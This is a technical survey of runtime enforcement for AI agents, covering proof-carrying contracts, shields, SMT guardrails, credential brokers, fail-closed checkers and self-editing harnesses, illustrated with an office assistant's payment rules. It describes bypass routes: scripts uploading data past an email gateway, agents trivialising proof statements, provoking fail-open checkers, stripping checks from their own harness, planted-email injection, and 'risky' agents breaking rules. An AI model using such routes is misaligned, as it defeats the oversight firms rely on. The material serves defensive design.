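In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the idea to advanced AI. They argue that proofs can constrain a system far more intelligent than its users, because no system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it is. They propose secure hardware that would run powerful software only if it came with a proof that it meets a specification. "Provable contracts" would apply the same check to physical actions. For example, a DNA synthesiser would operate only if given a proof of safety, which could stop a terrorist group from manufacturing a virus.

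Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023, they considered the last two the hardest. Proofs have since become easier because language models now find formal proofs at scale. The specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write with help from AI, may be the bigger obstacle. A formal statement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to write, but stating that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require a formal account of what it does in the body. The proposal relies on the claim that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely.

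They don't expect the verified software to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. But they would also let a system that nobody understands recommend actions if it proves each one safe. A vigilant agent can use this second approach, since its guarantees don't depend on how deliberation works.

### Shields

A shield analyses an action's consequences itself, so the agent doesn't have to prove they are acceptable. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions along the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes putting a shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action if and only if it is unsafe. When the action sets a continuous quantity,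 such as a speed, the replacement can be a nearby safe value, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The shield needs a model of the environment, which specifies what can happen after each action. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a state is safe if the agent has some strategy that keeps the run within safe states whatever the environment does. In the payment example, the environment is the bank, which chooses the fee:

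```
             pay 480                 fee 0 to 15
 [0 spent] ----------> [480 paid] ----------------> [480 to 495]  within limit
     |
     |       pay 490                 fee 0 to 10
     +---------X-----> [490 paid] ----------------> [490 to 500]  within limit
                           |
                           |         fee above 10
                           +----------------------> [over 500]    UNSAFE
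```

The state "490 paid" is within the limit, but the bank moves next and could exceed it by charging a €12 fee, which the assistant can't prevent. The shield therefore refuses the payment at the point marked X. To find all such states, the shield first marks the violations. It then works backwards, marking every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a marked one, until there are no more to add.

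Refusing every action that could go wrong may be too strict. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the probability of a violation after each available action and blocks the riskier ones. If only one transfer in a thousand costs more than €10, such a shield might allow the €490 payment.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the process for simple grid worlds, in which an agent has to avoid lava or an opponent. Its software generates the model from the simulated environment and computes the risk of every action in every state. An office has no such simulator. Even with a good model, the shield would have to analyse a very large number of combinations of emails, balances and pending payments.

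### What an agent must prove under a proof-carrying contract

In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the parties write a contract with clauses, such as a spending limit, that must hold at every moment. They also supply a model of each tool. The agent works as usual, but every tool call must carry a proof that it complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and controls access to the tools.

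Let *s* be a state of the firm's records, C(*s*) the statement that *s* satisfies the contract, and D(*a*, *s*, *s*′) the statement that, according to the model, call *a* can lead from *s* to *s*′ at some point while it runs. The agent sees only part of the state, its view *v*. To make call *a*, it must prove two things about every state *s* that satisfies the contract and matches *v*:

- D(*a*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′.
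- C(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ such that D(*a*, *s*, *s*′).

The second condition requires every possible outcome to be acceptable. Without the first condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. For example, if the model listed no outcomes for payments in dollars, any such payment would pass because it would have no unacceptable outcomes listed.

Suppose the assistant has paid the €480 invoice and now proposes to pay a €5 charge. If its view shows that the bank charged no fee on the invoice, the worst case is 480 + 5 + 15 = 500, so a proof exists. If the fee isn't visible yet, the firm may already have spent €495, so the worst case is €515 and the assistant can't make the payment until it has more information.

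Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could choose an easier one. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that made the required statement trivial by changing the notation in a proof-submission system.

The running example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, requires a rating of at least 7 for every hotel, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, the agent tries to send the passport in response to a planted email, and the Airlock rejects that call too, without having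 to recognise the email as an attack.

#### When the agent has no proof

If a proof fails, the call doesn't run, and the agent receives an error message giving the reason. It can then correct the proof, get help from a separate theorem prover or choose another action. Some harmless actions will remain blocked, because no general procedure can decide every statement of this kind and the agent may not find a proof in time.

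Because the world keeps changing between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs a control routine during that time. The routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each proof must remain valid for a stated number of control steps. If the agent never finishes the trip, the routine ends the contract by its deadline and refunds the fee that the family deposited for the agency.

Some resources have to be kept in reserve for the routine. Suppose an agent may spend €100 on cloud computing, its jobs cost at most €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. If the agent let the bill reach €95 before the routine stopped the jobs, the final bill could be €105. The contract therefore requires

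*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*,

where *b* is the current bill, *r* the maximum rate, *h* the time needed to stop and *B* the budget. With these numbers, the agent must leave €10 for the shutdown.

#### What the contract guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold from its start to its close, including during a call, even if the agent is malicious. They assume that the checker accepts only true statements, that the models cover everything the tools and outside events can do, that the control routine preserves the clauses, and that the Airlock runs as specified. They also assume that the agent is isolated, so it can act only through the Airlock.

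The approach can be more permissive than a fixed rule. A cap of €600 a night would keep three nights within the €2,000 budget but would reject a plan that costs €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the others. Under the contract, the agent can choose this plan because each booking leaves the total within budget. Any safe check based on the same models and the same view must also reject a call that fails the two conditions above.

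The definitions and proofs are available in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave an evaluation of practical use to later work. That evaluation would have to measure how often agents find the required proofs in time and how much useful work they complete.

### Whether "consistent" means "safe"

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, take proof-carrying code as their inspiration but don't rely on proofs from the agent. The agent must put its proposed action into a fixed format, which ordinary code translates into a logical formula. An SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy

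*s* ∧ *j* ∧ Φ,

where *s* describes the current state, *j* the action and Φ the safety axioms, the rules that must always hold. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable and the action runs. If not, the system blocks it.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the initial state satisfies the axioms and every action passes the check, then every state the agent can reach satisfies the axioms. The proof is by induction, like the proof of soundness for vigilant agents in general. It assumes "structured intent fidelity", which means that the real action does what the formula describes and has no side effects that the formula omits. They acknowledge that turning open-ended intentions into accurate formulas remains unsolved.

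Satisfiability is a weaker condition than safety. It means that at least one outcome is consistent with the axioms, whereas a proof of safety must cover every outcome. For the €490 payment with a fee *f*, the formula would be

total = 490 + *f*, 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 15, total ≤ 500.

The solver can choose *f* = 5, so the formula is satisfiable and the payment runs. The bank can then charge €12. To prove the payment safe, the solver should look for a violation instead:

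total = 490 + *f*, 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 15, total > 500.

Here the second search finds *f* = 12, so the enforcement phase should refuse the payment. An action is proved safe only if this search finds nothing.

The two tests agree when the formula fixes every relevant value, because the action then has only one outcome and is safe if that outcome is acceptable. Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to this case, since their model gives each action exactly one resulting state. A firm that added uncertain fees to the formula without changing the test would lose the guarantee.

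The experiments also use actions with definite results. In one, an agent could transfer at most 500 a day and needed special privileges to change the limit. The attacks split a large transfer into small ones or tried to raise the limit. With five of the six models, the solver made the right decision in every run, and the sixth model produced no valid runs. A language model used as a judge was right in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds, not counting the agent's work. Wu and colleagues describe these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark.

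### Subgoals that the agent sets for itself

An agent working on a long task may set new goals, and a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user never approved. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software and to direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but a review must take place between the two actions. If the agent replaces its goal with "get the site to respond", it might skip the review.

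Their system checks each new subgoal before the agent can pursue it. The user or a trusted service first approves a formal description of the task. For each subgoal, the agent submits a list of the action sequences that it might lead to. Let K be this set, K₀ the set allowed by the parent goal, and L the set that the whole task still permits after the actions taken so far. The subgoal must satisfy

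K ⊆ K₀ ∩ L.

It must also stay within the parent's resource limits, keep any unfinished obligations and avoid forbidden states. A second check runs immediately before each action with an external effect. If the rules or relevant facts have changed since the approval, the agent needs new approval.

Zhu and Wang prove two main theorems:

- Safety: the executed actions always form a sequence that the task permits, and none of them leads to a forbidden state in the model. Subgoals can't expand the agent's resources or discard its obligations.
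- Conditional success: if the system marks the whole task as complete, with all its obligations met, the final state satisfies the condition that the task set for success.

For R3, the firm could make the ledger entry a condition for completing any payment task. The assistant then couldn't replace "pay the invoice and record it" with "pay the invoice" and close the task. But it could still pay the invoice and never finish the task, since the success theorem doesn't guarantee that a task ends.

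Both theorems assume the premises of the general soundness proof, such as complete mediation, and a model that covers every action's possible effects. The proofs don't show that a particular program meets these conditions, that the approved task is a good one, or that the task's formal description matches what the user asked for in ordinary language.

Zhu and Wang tested their program on 48 harmful changes of plan and 48 harmless counterparts. It prevented every forbidden state and completed all the harmless cases. A simpler check with access to the full history and the proposed future actions missed 11 harmful cases, where the problem was a resource limit, outdated information or the way subgoals were combined. The changes of plan were prepared for the tests, so the results don't measure how often real agents propose harmful ones. The method also depends on small, well-defined tasks, because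 the program accepts at most 256 possible continuations for a subgoal and blocks any subgoal with more as undecided.

### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to all these designs is that a proof holds only for a model of the world. If the bank charges €40 in a case the model omits, the €480 payment breaks the limit despite its valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite studies that traced failures in formally verified systems to the specifications and to interactions with unverified components.

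Ciliberto and colleagues divide the problem into two conditions, fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the records describe the world correctly, which depends on exactly what each record claims. If a hotel cancels a reservation, the record "the room is reserved" becomes false, but "the hotel confirmed the booking at noon" is still true. Adequacy means that whenever the records satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified. The parties may still have specified the wrong thing. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could prove that every step complies with the contract and still book a useless trip.

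One reply is that narrow digital settings can be modelled closely, because people design their rules and can restrict who acts in them. For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues have the payment routine record the maximum cost of each transfer before sending it. If the payment service accepts instructions only from this routine and never charges more than the recorded maximum, then

actual spending ≤ recorded maximum costs ≤ budget.

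The agent's proofs establish the inequality on the right. The inequality on the left depends on access to the payment credentials and on the service's behaviour. The firm can inspect the access controls and make the service contractually responsible for its charges. The model doesn't have to be exact. If it overstates the possible fee, the Airlock blocks some harmless payments but still keeps the total within the limit.

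This reply is convincing for R2 but less so for R1. A model can record which document went to which recipient, and in the travel example the agent never receives the passport's contents, so it can't copy them into a message. The firm could protect its price list the same way if the assistant never had to read it. Once the assistant has read the list, the model has to account for everything an email might reveal. The contract could specify an "expert", such as a fixed language model, to judge each email, but the proof would then show only that the expert had approved the email, not that the email was harmless. The reply is weaker still for Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, since nobody designed the human body to follow a specification.

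### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A different problem arises when an agent has to prove that another agent's reasoning is sound. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, builds on work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In one example, a machine M reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. M may perform an action only after proving a statement A. To save time, M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

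Surprisingly, M still can't act. The report tells M that A is provable in S, but M needs A itself. To get from one to the other, it would have to prove in S that "if A is provable in S, then A is true". Löb's theorem states that

if S proves (Prov(A) → A), then S proves A,

where Prov(A) means "A is provable in S". So M can establish this link only for statements that it can already prove without the assistant. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the link amounts to saying that S never proves 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove this unless it is in fact inconsistent.

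M can avoid the problem by asking for the assistant's proof and checking it line by line, as proof-carrying systems do. The Airlock never has to establish that the agent reasons soundly, because it checks a separate proof for each call. People outside the system decide to trust the checker's logic.

This solution isn't available if M hands over its work to a successor that will act independently. M would have to prove in advance that whatever the successor concludes will be true, without seeing the individual proofs. M would face the same difficulty in rewriting its own reasoning code, since it can't prove even its current reasoning sound. M could use a stronger proof system to approve a successor that reasons in a weaker one, but if each successor did the same, the systems would become weaker with every generation.

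Weaver suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which returns to the easier problem of the assistant. For successors that do act, Weaver adds a symbol, □, meaning that a statement is "assertible", or rationally justified. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It has no general rule that assertible statements are true, so it avoids the contradiction that such a rule would cause.

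Each machine may then act if it proves that the action makes success assertible a certain number of times, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Let this number be κ₁ for M and κ₂ for its successor, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When M reasons about the successor's proof, it adds one more "assertible", which gives the κ₁ that M needs. The successor can approve a third machine in the same way, and so on without end. No ordinary whole number can fall by one forever without reaching zero, so Weaver treats the κs as symbols with no definite value. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and thinks the problem is unlikely to have a standard one unless someone reformulates it.

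## Making sure every action is checked and the checker cannot be altered

Every guarantee so far assumes that no action reaches the bank or the mail server without passing the check, and that the assistant can't alter the check. Whether these assumptions hold depends on where the firm puts the check, who holds the passwords, and whether anything can change between the verdict and the action, so a better policy can't make them true.

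### Where the check can sit

The firm can intercept an action inside the agent's program, at a gateway in front of its tools, in the operating system or on the network. Checks closer to the model have more information about what an action means, but they are usually easier to bypass.

| Place | What reaches the check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Tool calls, the user's request, the conversation | Code that calls a tool without going through the check |
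| Tool gateway | Tool names and arguments | Shell commands, local files, direct network connections |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made, even by scripts | The purpose of an action, the contents of encrypted messages |
| Network | Destinations, and contents if the proxy can decrypt them | Actions on the machine itself, leaks through permitted destinations |

For the €480 payment, a check inside the program receives `pay(supplier, 480)` and the user's request. A gateway receives the same call, but gets the user's request only if the agent's program passes it on. The operating system detects an encrypted connection to the bank but not the amount, so a check there can't apply R2. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) rates checks in the operating system as the hardest to bypass, but they can't meet the paper's specification by themselves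 because they lack the session's context.

If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the firm may control none of these places. Errico proposes that the vendor consult the firm's policy engine and wait for its answer before running each tool. The firm then has to trust the vendor to do this for every tool.

Firms often check agents' actions in several places and expect a policy to mean the same thing in each. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. A wrapper in the agent's program, a tool gateway, a network proxy and a coding agent's hook all consulted one policy engine. Whenever the gateway, proxy and hook could represent a test case, they gave the same decision as the wrapper, apart from one fault in the hook. But of 1,540 cases, the gateway couldn't represent 1,195, the hook 1,188 and the proxy 367. The test setup accounts for most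 of these cases at the gateway and the hook, but not for 317 at the gateway and 331 at the hook. For instance, a gateway that receives only a tool's name and arguments may be unable to apply a rule about the network address the tool will contact.

The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds at the wrapper and 91.8 at the gateway, measured on one laptop.

### Email checks and code with network access

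Suppose the firm checks R1 only at the gateway for `send_email`, and the assistant also has a tool for running code. After the gateway blocks the price list, the assistant can write a script that uploads the file to the attacker's web server. The upload doesn't pass through the email gateway, so it isn't checked against R1 and the attacker still gets the price list.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns about the same combination, a command shell with unrestricted outbound access, and recommends testing tools together as well as separately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls for uniform limits on outbound traffic from browsers, APIs, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on skills, since an attacker can switch to any channel without them. It found that only one agent, NemoClaw, filtered traffic at this level.

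Restricting the environment removes the need to predict what the script will do, which no program can do for every script. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under such restrictions. All their traffic goes through a proxy that permits only listed destinations, and they can't reconfigure it. They can write only to a small workspace, and they run under an account that can't gain administrator rights. In the office, the script could no longer reach the attacker's server, so a leak would have to go through the email gateway or a permitted destination. If the list included a document-sharing site where the attacker had an account, the script could still upload the price list there.

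The operating system can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. In *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a rule can require a coding agent to run tests before committing its changes. A check on tool calls misses a `git commit` inside a script the agent wrote earlier, but ActPlane intercepts the commit when the script starts Git and reports the broken rule to the agent. It also labels programs, files and connections and passes the labels along as data moves, much as FIDES does for tool results. On a benchmark of policy compliance, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, including FIDES, and added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads.

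ActPlane can't recognise every equivalent action. For example, a rule about the `git` command doesn't cover a custom Git program, although the program's file writes and connections remain visible. ActPlane also doesn't inspect file contents. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 policies in the instructions that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Operating-system events were enough to enforce about 45% of these policies, while another 38% depended on file contents and 17% concerned matters such as how the agent explains its work.

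### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The bank accepts a payment only with a valid credential, such as a password, key or token. If the assistant holds one, a script can pay the attacker directly, without any check of R2. If only the enforcement phase holds the credential, the bank rejects the script's request. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this principle to cloud infrastructure. Only a broker, a trusted program between the agent and the service, holds credentials that can change production systems, and it uses them only after verifying a certificate for the action. If agents keep standing credentials, they can bypass the broker.

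*Agent Authenticator* (2026) argues that agents get the worst kind of credential, one that anyone can copy and use, with far more permissions than the task requires. It proposes keeping the keys in hardware, limiting each key to one service, and having a person sign a mandate that defines what the agent may do. Trusted software, instead of the agent, determines which service a key is for, so an agent misled by a planted email can't use the bank's key on an imitation of the bank's website.

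*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker written in only about 160 lines of Python. It issues short-lived tokens. Agents can add restrictions to a token but can't remove them, so an agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its authority. Four attacks, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, succeeded against the default system but failed against the broker. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial vault in which the agent names a service and the vault adds the credential. The agent completed authenticated calls without holding a reusable credential. The calls to outside services only read data, so the test didn't cover payments.

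OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, each for one task and one resource, stored outside the model's context. It also points out that stopping an agent doesn't cancel tokens already issued to other services, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. After discovering the planted email, the firm would therefore have to stop the agent and cancel the tokens.

Withholding credentials from the assistant helps enforce R2 more than R1. The assistant needs the firm's credential to pay from the firm's account, but it can upload a file to the attacker's server without one, so enforcing R1 still depends on restricting the network. Enforcing R2 also requires the broker to get a verdict for each payment instead of paying whatever the assistant requests.

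### When the checker fails

A checker may crash, respond too slowly or receive a request it can't process. A system "fails closed" if it then refuses the action and "fails open" if it lets the action through. Errico's specification forbids failing open and requires the system to deny a deferred action that times out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a September 2026 design decision by Microsoft to adopt an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" for its agent governance toolkit.

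Shaw's system fails open by default and raises an alert, even for agents whose policy is supposed to block violations. Because of the fault in the hook, five of the generated test calls were never checked by the policy engine. The system refused these calls under the fail-closed setting, though it recorded no decision, but under the default setting it did not stop them and only increased a counter of missing evidence. A hijacked agent could try to provoke such failures, since it chooses its own arguments.

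Shaw's policy engine also guards against its own mistakes by having two separately written programs evaluate each request. If they disagree about which rules the request breaks, the engine returns no decision. To test this, Shaw introduced small errors into the programs' code. Among the errors that still let the code load, 66% made the programs disagree on at least one case, and no test caught 25%. Some of the uncaught errors may have been harmless, but the comparison can't catch an error in code that both programs share.

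Failing closed stops the assistant from acting while the checker is down. If the checker crashes just after the €480 payment, the assistant can't make the ledger entry. Refusal protects R1 and R2 but can prevent the assistant from satisfying R3, so someone at the firm needs another way to make the entry.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

Suppose the enforcement phase approves a €480 payment to the supplier, and a script changes the account number before the broker sends it. The verdict was correct, but for a different payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, published in September 2026, specifies how to prevent this. The system writes the final action in a standard form and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail changes:

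id(*x*) = SHA-256(standard form of *x*).

SHA-256 is a widely used function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The fingerprint goes into a release contract, which records the decision and everything it depended on. In the paper's example, an agent transfers USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar:

| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Transfer at most 10,000 to Alice, within a 1,000-second window |
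| Exact action | Transfer 7,500 to Alice, with a fee of at most 25 |
| Root policy | At most 10,000, to an approved recipient, with enough money in the account |
| Operational policy | At most 9,000, with the required number of approvals |
| Evidence and context | The recipient list, the balance, the approvals and the state of the account |
| Decision | Allow, with the time and the reasoning |
| Conditions of use | A period of validity, the issuer and a unique number |

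The contract by itself doesn't authorise anything. That takes a separate execution grant, and the process has four steps:

1. An adjudicator evaluates the action and returns the verdict with its reasoning.
2. A verifier checks the contract against the original inputs and that reasoning.
3. An issuer creates a grant for this one action, but only from a verified contract whose verdict is "allow".
4. Immediately before the transfer, a redemption interface checks the contract and the grant against current conditions. It then marks the grant as used and releases the transfer, in one indivisible step.

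If the agent replaces Alice with Bob, the fingerprint no longer matches and the transfer fails. The grant can't outlast the request, either policy or any piece of evidence, so in this example it lasts less than 17 minutes. An administrator can revoke it earlier, and it becomes unusable if either policy, the evidence or the relevant context changes, even if the new policy would still allow the transfer.

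These conditions could stop two assistants that share the €500 limit from exceeding it when each gets a €300 payment approved at the same time. If the total is part of the context, the first payment changes the context and makes the second grant unusable. The second assistant then has to request a new decision, which will be "deny".

The fourth step is the hardest to build. The developers' program keeps its grants in memory and uses a lock to prevent anything from happening between the last check and a simulated transfer. In 100 tests that tried to use and revoke a grant at the same time, no transfer followed a revocation. The program also gave the expected result in 34 fixed cases and 15 checks of contracts and grants. A real bank is a separate system, and if the connection drops after the grant is marked as used, the firm may not know whether the payment went through. The profile also leaves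 it to the firm to ensure that every payment needs a grant, that the evidence is true and that the payment service executes exactly what the grant describes.

Binding doesn't help if a person approves the wrong action. Errico cites research showing that attackers can forge approval prompts or make them describe something other than what will run. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A payment prompt should therefore show the amount and account number, taken from the same data that produced the fingerprint.

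### AARM, the five planes and OpenAI's guidance

Errico's specification has six mandatory requirements. A compliant system must:

- intercept actions before they run;
- keep a record of the session;
- compare each action with the policy and the user's intent;
- be able to allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or ask a person;
- produce signed receipts;
- link each action to the people, services and agents behind it.

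Limiting each credential to one action is only a recommendation, which is a weakness because an agent with a broad credential may be able to bypass the check.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), the reasoning plane decides on an action and four other planes carry out the decision. For a payment, the network plane opens a route to the bank and the identity plane issues a short-lived credential. The endpoint plane checks the machine the agent runs on, and the data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve. The system can intervene at seven points, from when a plan is formed to when the audit record is sealed, and the fifth is the last point at which it can stop an action before it takes effect.

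Tallam argues against letting each plane decide independently, because each has only part of the context and all of them might approve an action that the agent has no authority to take. OpenAI instead recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, for example by having the payment action enforce its own threshold. The best arrangement depends on the rule. A €500 daily limit enforced by the bank would hold even if the central checker miscounted. The bank can't determine whether an email reveals the price list, so R1 needs a component that can trace where the email's contents came from.

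Tallam allows some low-risk actions to proceed before every plane has finished, and rolls them back if a plane then fails. This is weaker than a full check before execution, and Tallam requires the policy to explicitly authorise irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees without formally proving them, and has built only the core of the policy engine.

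OpenAI also separates enforced controls from advisory ones. A model that reviews actions can flag unclear cases, but it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Isolation sometimes fails, and both Errico and OpenAI recommend several layers of control.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

Some agents can edit their own harness, the software that builds the model's prompts and runs its tools. If the check is part of the harness, the agent can remove it. *EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes Exo, a system that lets an agent rewrite its harness during a task, except for some parts that the agent cannot change.

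The agent may change its prompts, tools, memory management and calls to the model, and even its method for deciding what to improve. The protected part stores credentials, controls access to the agent's working environment and keeps a history that the agent can extend but not erase. It also contains a "guardian", which tests each new version before activating it. Let *h*ₜ be the harness code in use, *h*′ a proposed replacement and G the guardian's test. Then

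*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*′ if G(*h*′) = 1, and *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ otherwise.

Krentsel and colleagues prove that if the original code has some property and the guardian accepts only code with that property, then every version has the property when the guardian installs it. The default guardian tests only whether the code builds. A version without the check for R1 would still build, so the default guardian would accept it.

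The firm would therefore have to keep the enforcement phase in the protected part. The assistant could then rewrite how it reads emails and plans payments without weakening the guarantee, because the soundness proof doesn't depend on how the assistant deliberates. Nobody would have to prove that the new version reasons soundly, a proof that Löb's theorem makes difficult.

Krentsel and colleagues tested whether self-editing makes agents cheaper and more successful. In the online game RuneScape, their self-editing agent, Exo, completed combat and crafting goals at 12–53% lower model cost than two other agents, Codex and Pi. It changed its own code sixteen times during the combat task, for example to combine repeated attacks into one tool. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Exo and a version that couldn't edit itself both passed 96.9% of new tasks, but Exo's cost was 61% lower. The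 benefit disappeared when tasks had little in common, as in RuneScape's quests, where Exo spent $0.28 per point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi.

None of these tests involved an agent trying to break into the protected part, and Exo's development configuration doesn't enforce the separation. The protected part also has about 20,000 lines of code, far more to verify than the broker's 160.

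#### Who may change the policy

Krentsel and colleagues would let an agent propose new tests for the guardian, but someone else would have to authorise any change to what the guardian accepts. Similarly, in ActPlane the agent can't change rules loaded before it starts, but it may add its own. An action runs only if it satisfies both sets, so the planted email can't cause the assistant to give itself permission to send the price list. The email might still lead the assistant to add a rule that blocks its own ledger entries. ActPlane would allow this rule, but it would stop the assistant from satisfying R3, so an administrator must be able to remove rules the agent has added.

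Only the firm's administrators should be able to loosen R1 through R3, using an account the assistant can't use. If the password for that account is in a mailbox the assistant reads, the assistant can change the policy too.

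## How the agent plans under a policy and responds to refusals

If the assistant pays a €30 bill before the €480 invoice, R2 blocks the invoice for the rest of the day. An assistant that knows the rule can pay the invoice today, when it is due, and leave the smaller bill until tomorrow, while one that doesn't may learn of the problem only when the invoice is refused.

### AOPL

To plan within rules, an agent needs them in a form it can reason about. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) introduced AOPL, a language for specifying what an agent may do and must do in a changing environment. Like KAoS, it has authorisation and obligation rules, but an AOPL obligation can also require the agent to refrain from an action.

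Rules can be strict or defeasible. A defeasible rule contains the word "normally" and allows exceptions. A strict rule always overrides a defeasible rule that conflicts with it, and the author can specify which of two defeasible rules takes priority. In an informal version of the notation, the firm might write R2 and R3 like this, with an extra rule about suppliers:

```
normally permitted(pay(I, V))   if supplier_on_file(I)
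not permitted(pay(I, V))        if spent_today(S) and S + V > 500
obliged(enter(I))               if paid(I) and not entered(I)
```

Here I is an invoice and V is its amount. AOPL distinguishes three grades of compliance with authorisations:

- Strong: the rules permit the action, such as paying €480 to a supplier on file.
- Weak: the rules neither permit nor forbid it, such as paying €480 to an unknown account.
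- None: the rules forbid it, such as paying another €30 that day. The strict limit overrides the "normally permitted" rule.

An agent either complies with an obligation or doesn't. The third rule is stricter than R3 because an AOPL obligation applies at every step where its condition holds. The assistant would have to make the ledger entry immediately after the payment, whereas R3 lets it make the entry later.

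### Planning with APIA

Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, use AOPL to choose future actions, whereas Gelfond and Lobo's method checks actions that agents have already taken. An APIA agent repeatedly interprets its observations, attempts the next action in its plan and records what happened. Its controller can give it a goal such as "the invoice is paid in compliance with the policy". A plan below the required grade of compliance doesn't achieve this goal, so the agent looks for another plan.

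The controller also chooses how strictly the agent follows the authorisation rules. For example:

- A "paranoid" agent takes only strongly compliant actions.
- A "subordinate" agent also accepts weakly compliant ones.
- A "best effort" agent prefers the highest available grade but breaks a rule if it has no other way to reach its goal.
- A "utilitarian" agent ignores the policy.

In one test scenario, an agent called Alice has to walk through an office and greet Bob. She may greet him if he isn't busy or if she has knocked on his door. On the way, she sees that Bob has started working. The paranoid and best-effort versions of Alice make a new plan that includes knocking, while the utilitarian version greets him without knocking. In a harder scenario, Bob is Alice's supervisor, and a strict rule forbids her to greet him while he is busy. The paranoid agent waits for the situation to change,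 and the best-effort agent greets him anyway.

A best-effort planner can therefore deliberately propose an action that violates the policy, so it still needs a separate enforcement phase. APIA also treats all past actions as compliant, so an agent that has broken a rule can return to following the rules. To plan under R2, the assistant would need the current state to include the day's total, as in `spent_today(S)` above.

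### Behaviour modes and penalties

*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) lets a controller change the agent's attitude to the rules during a task, such as a rescue. It uses three behaviour modes from earlier work by Harders and Inclezan. Safe agents prefer explicitly permitted actions, and Normal agents prefer short plans. Neither takes forbidden actions, but Risky agents ignore the rules.

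The main example is a robot that must collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a three-by-three grid. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk squares, and in Normal mode it must avoid only high-risk ones. In one layout, the Safe plan had 14 actions and the Normal plan had 12. The Risky plan had 7 because the robot collected the silver first, out of order. When the controller switched it from Safe to Normal and then to Risky, the robot made a new plan at each switch and finished in 10 actions.

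In two mining layouts, Safe and Normal plans took 0.6 to 1.7 seconds to compute, and Risky plans took less than 0.2. In a larger test with 14 layouts of connected rooms, planning took 7 to 10 seconds, or 13 to 16 when the mode changed once.

Risky mode treats all violations alike, so driving slightly over the speed limit counts the same as driving far above it. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) attach penalty points to AOPL rules. Their planner normally minimises penalties first and time second, and reverses this order in an emergency. For one trip through a simulated town, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 points for speeding and entering a prohibited street. The normal plan took 67 units and incurred no points.

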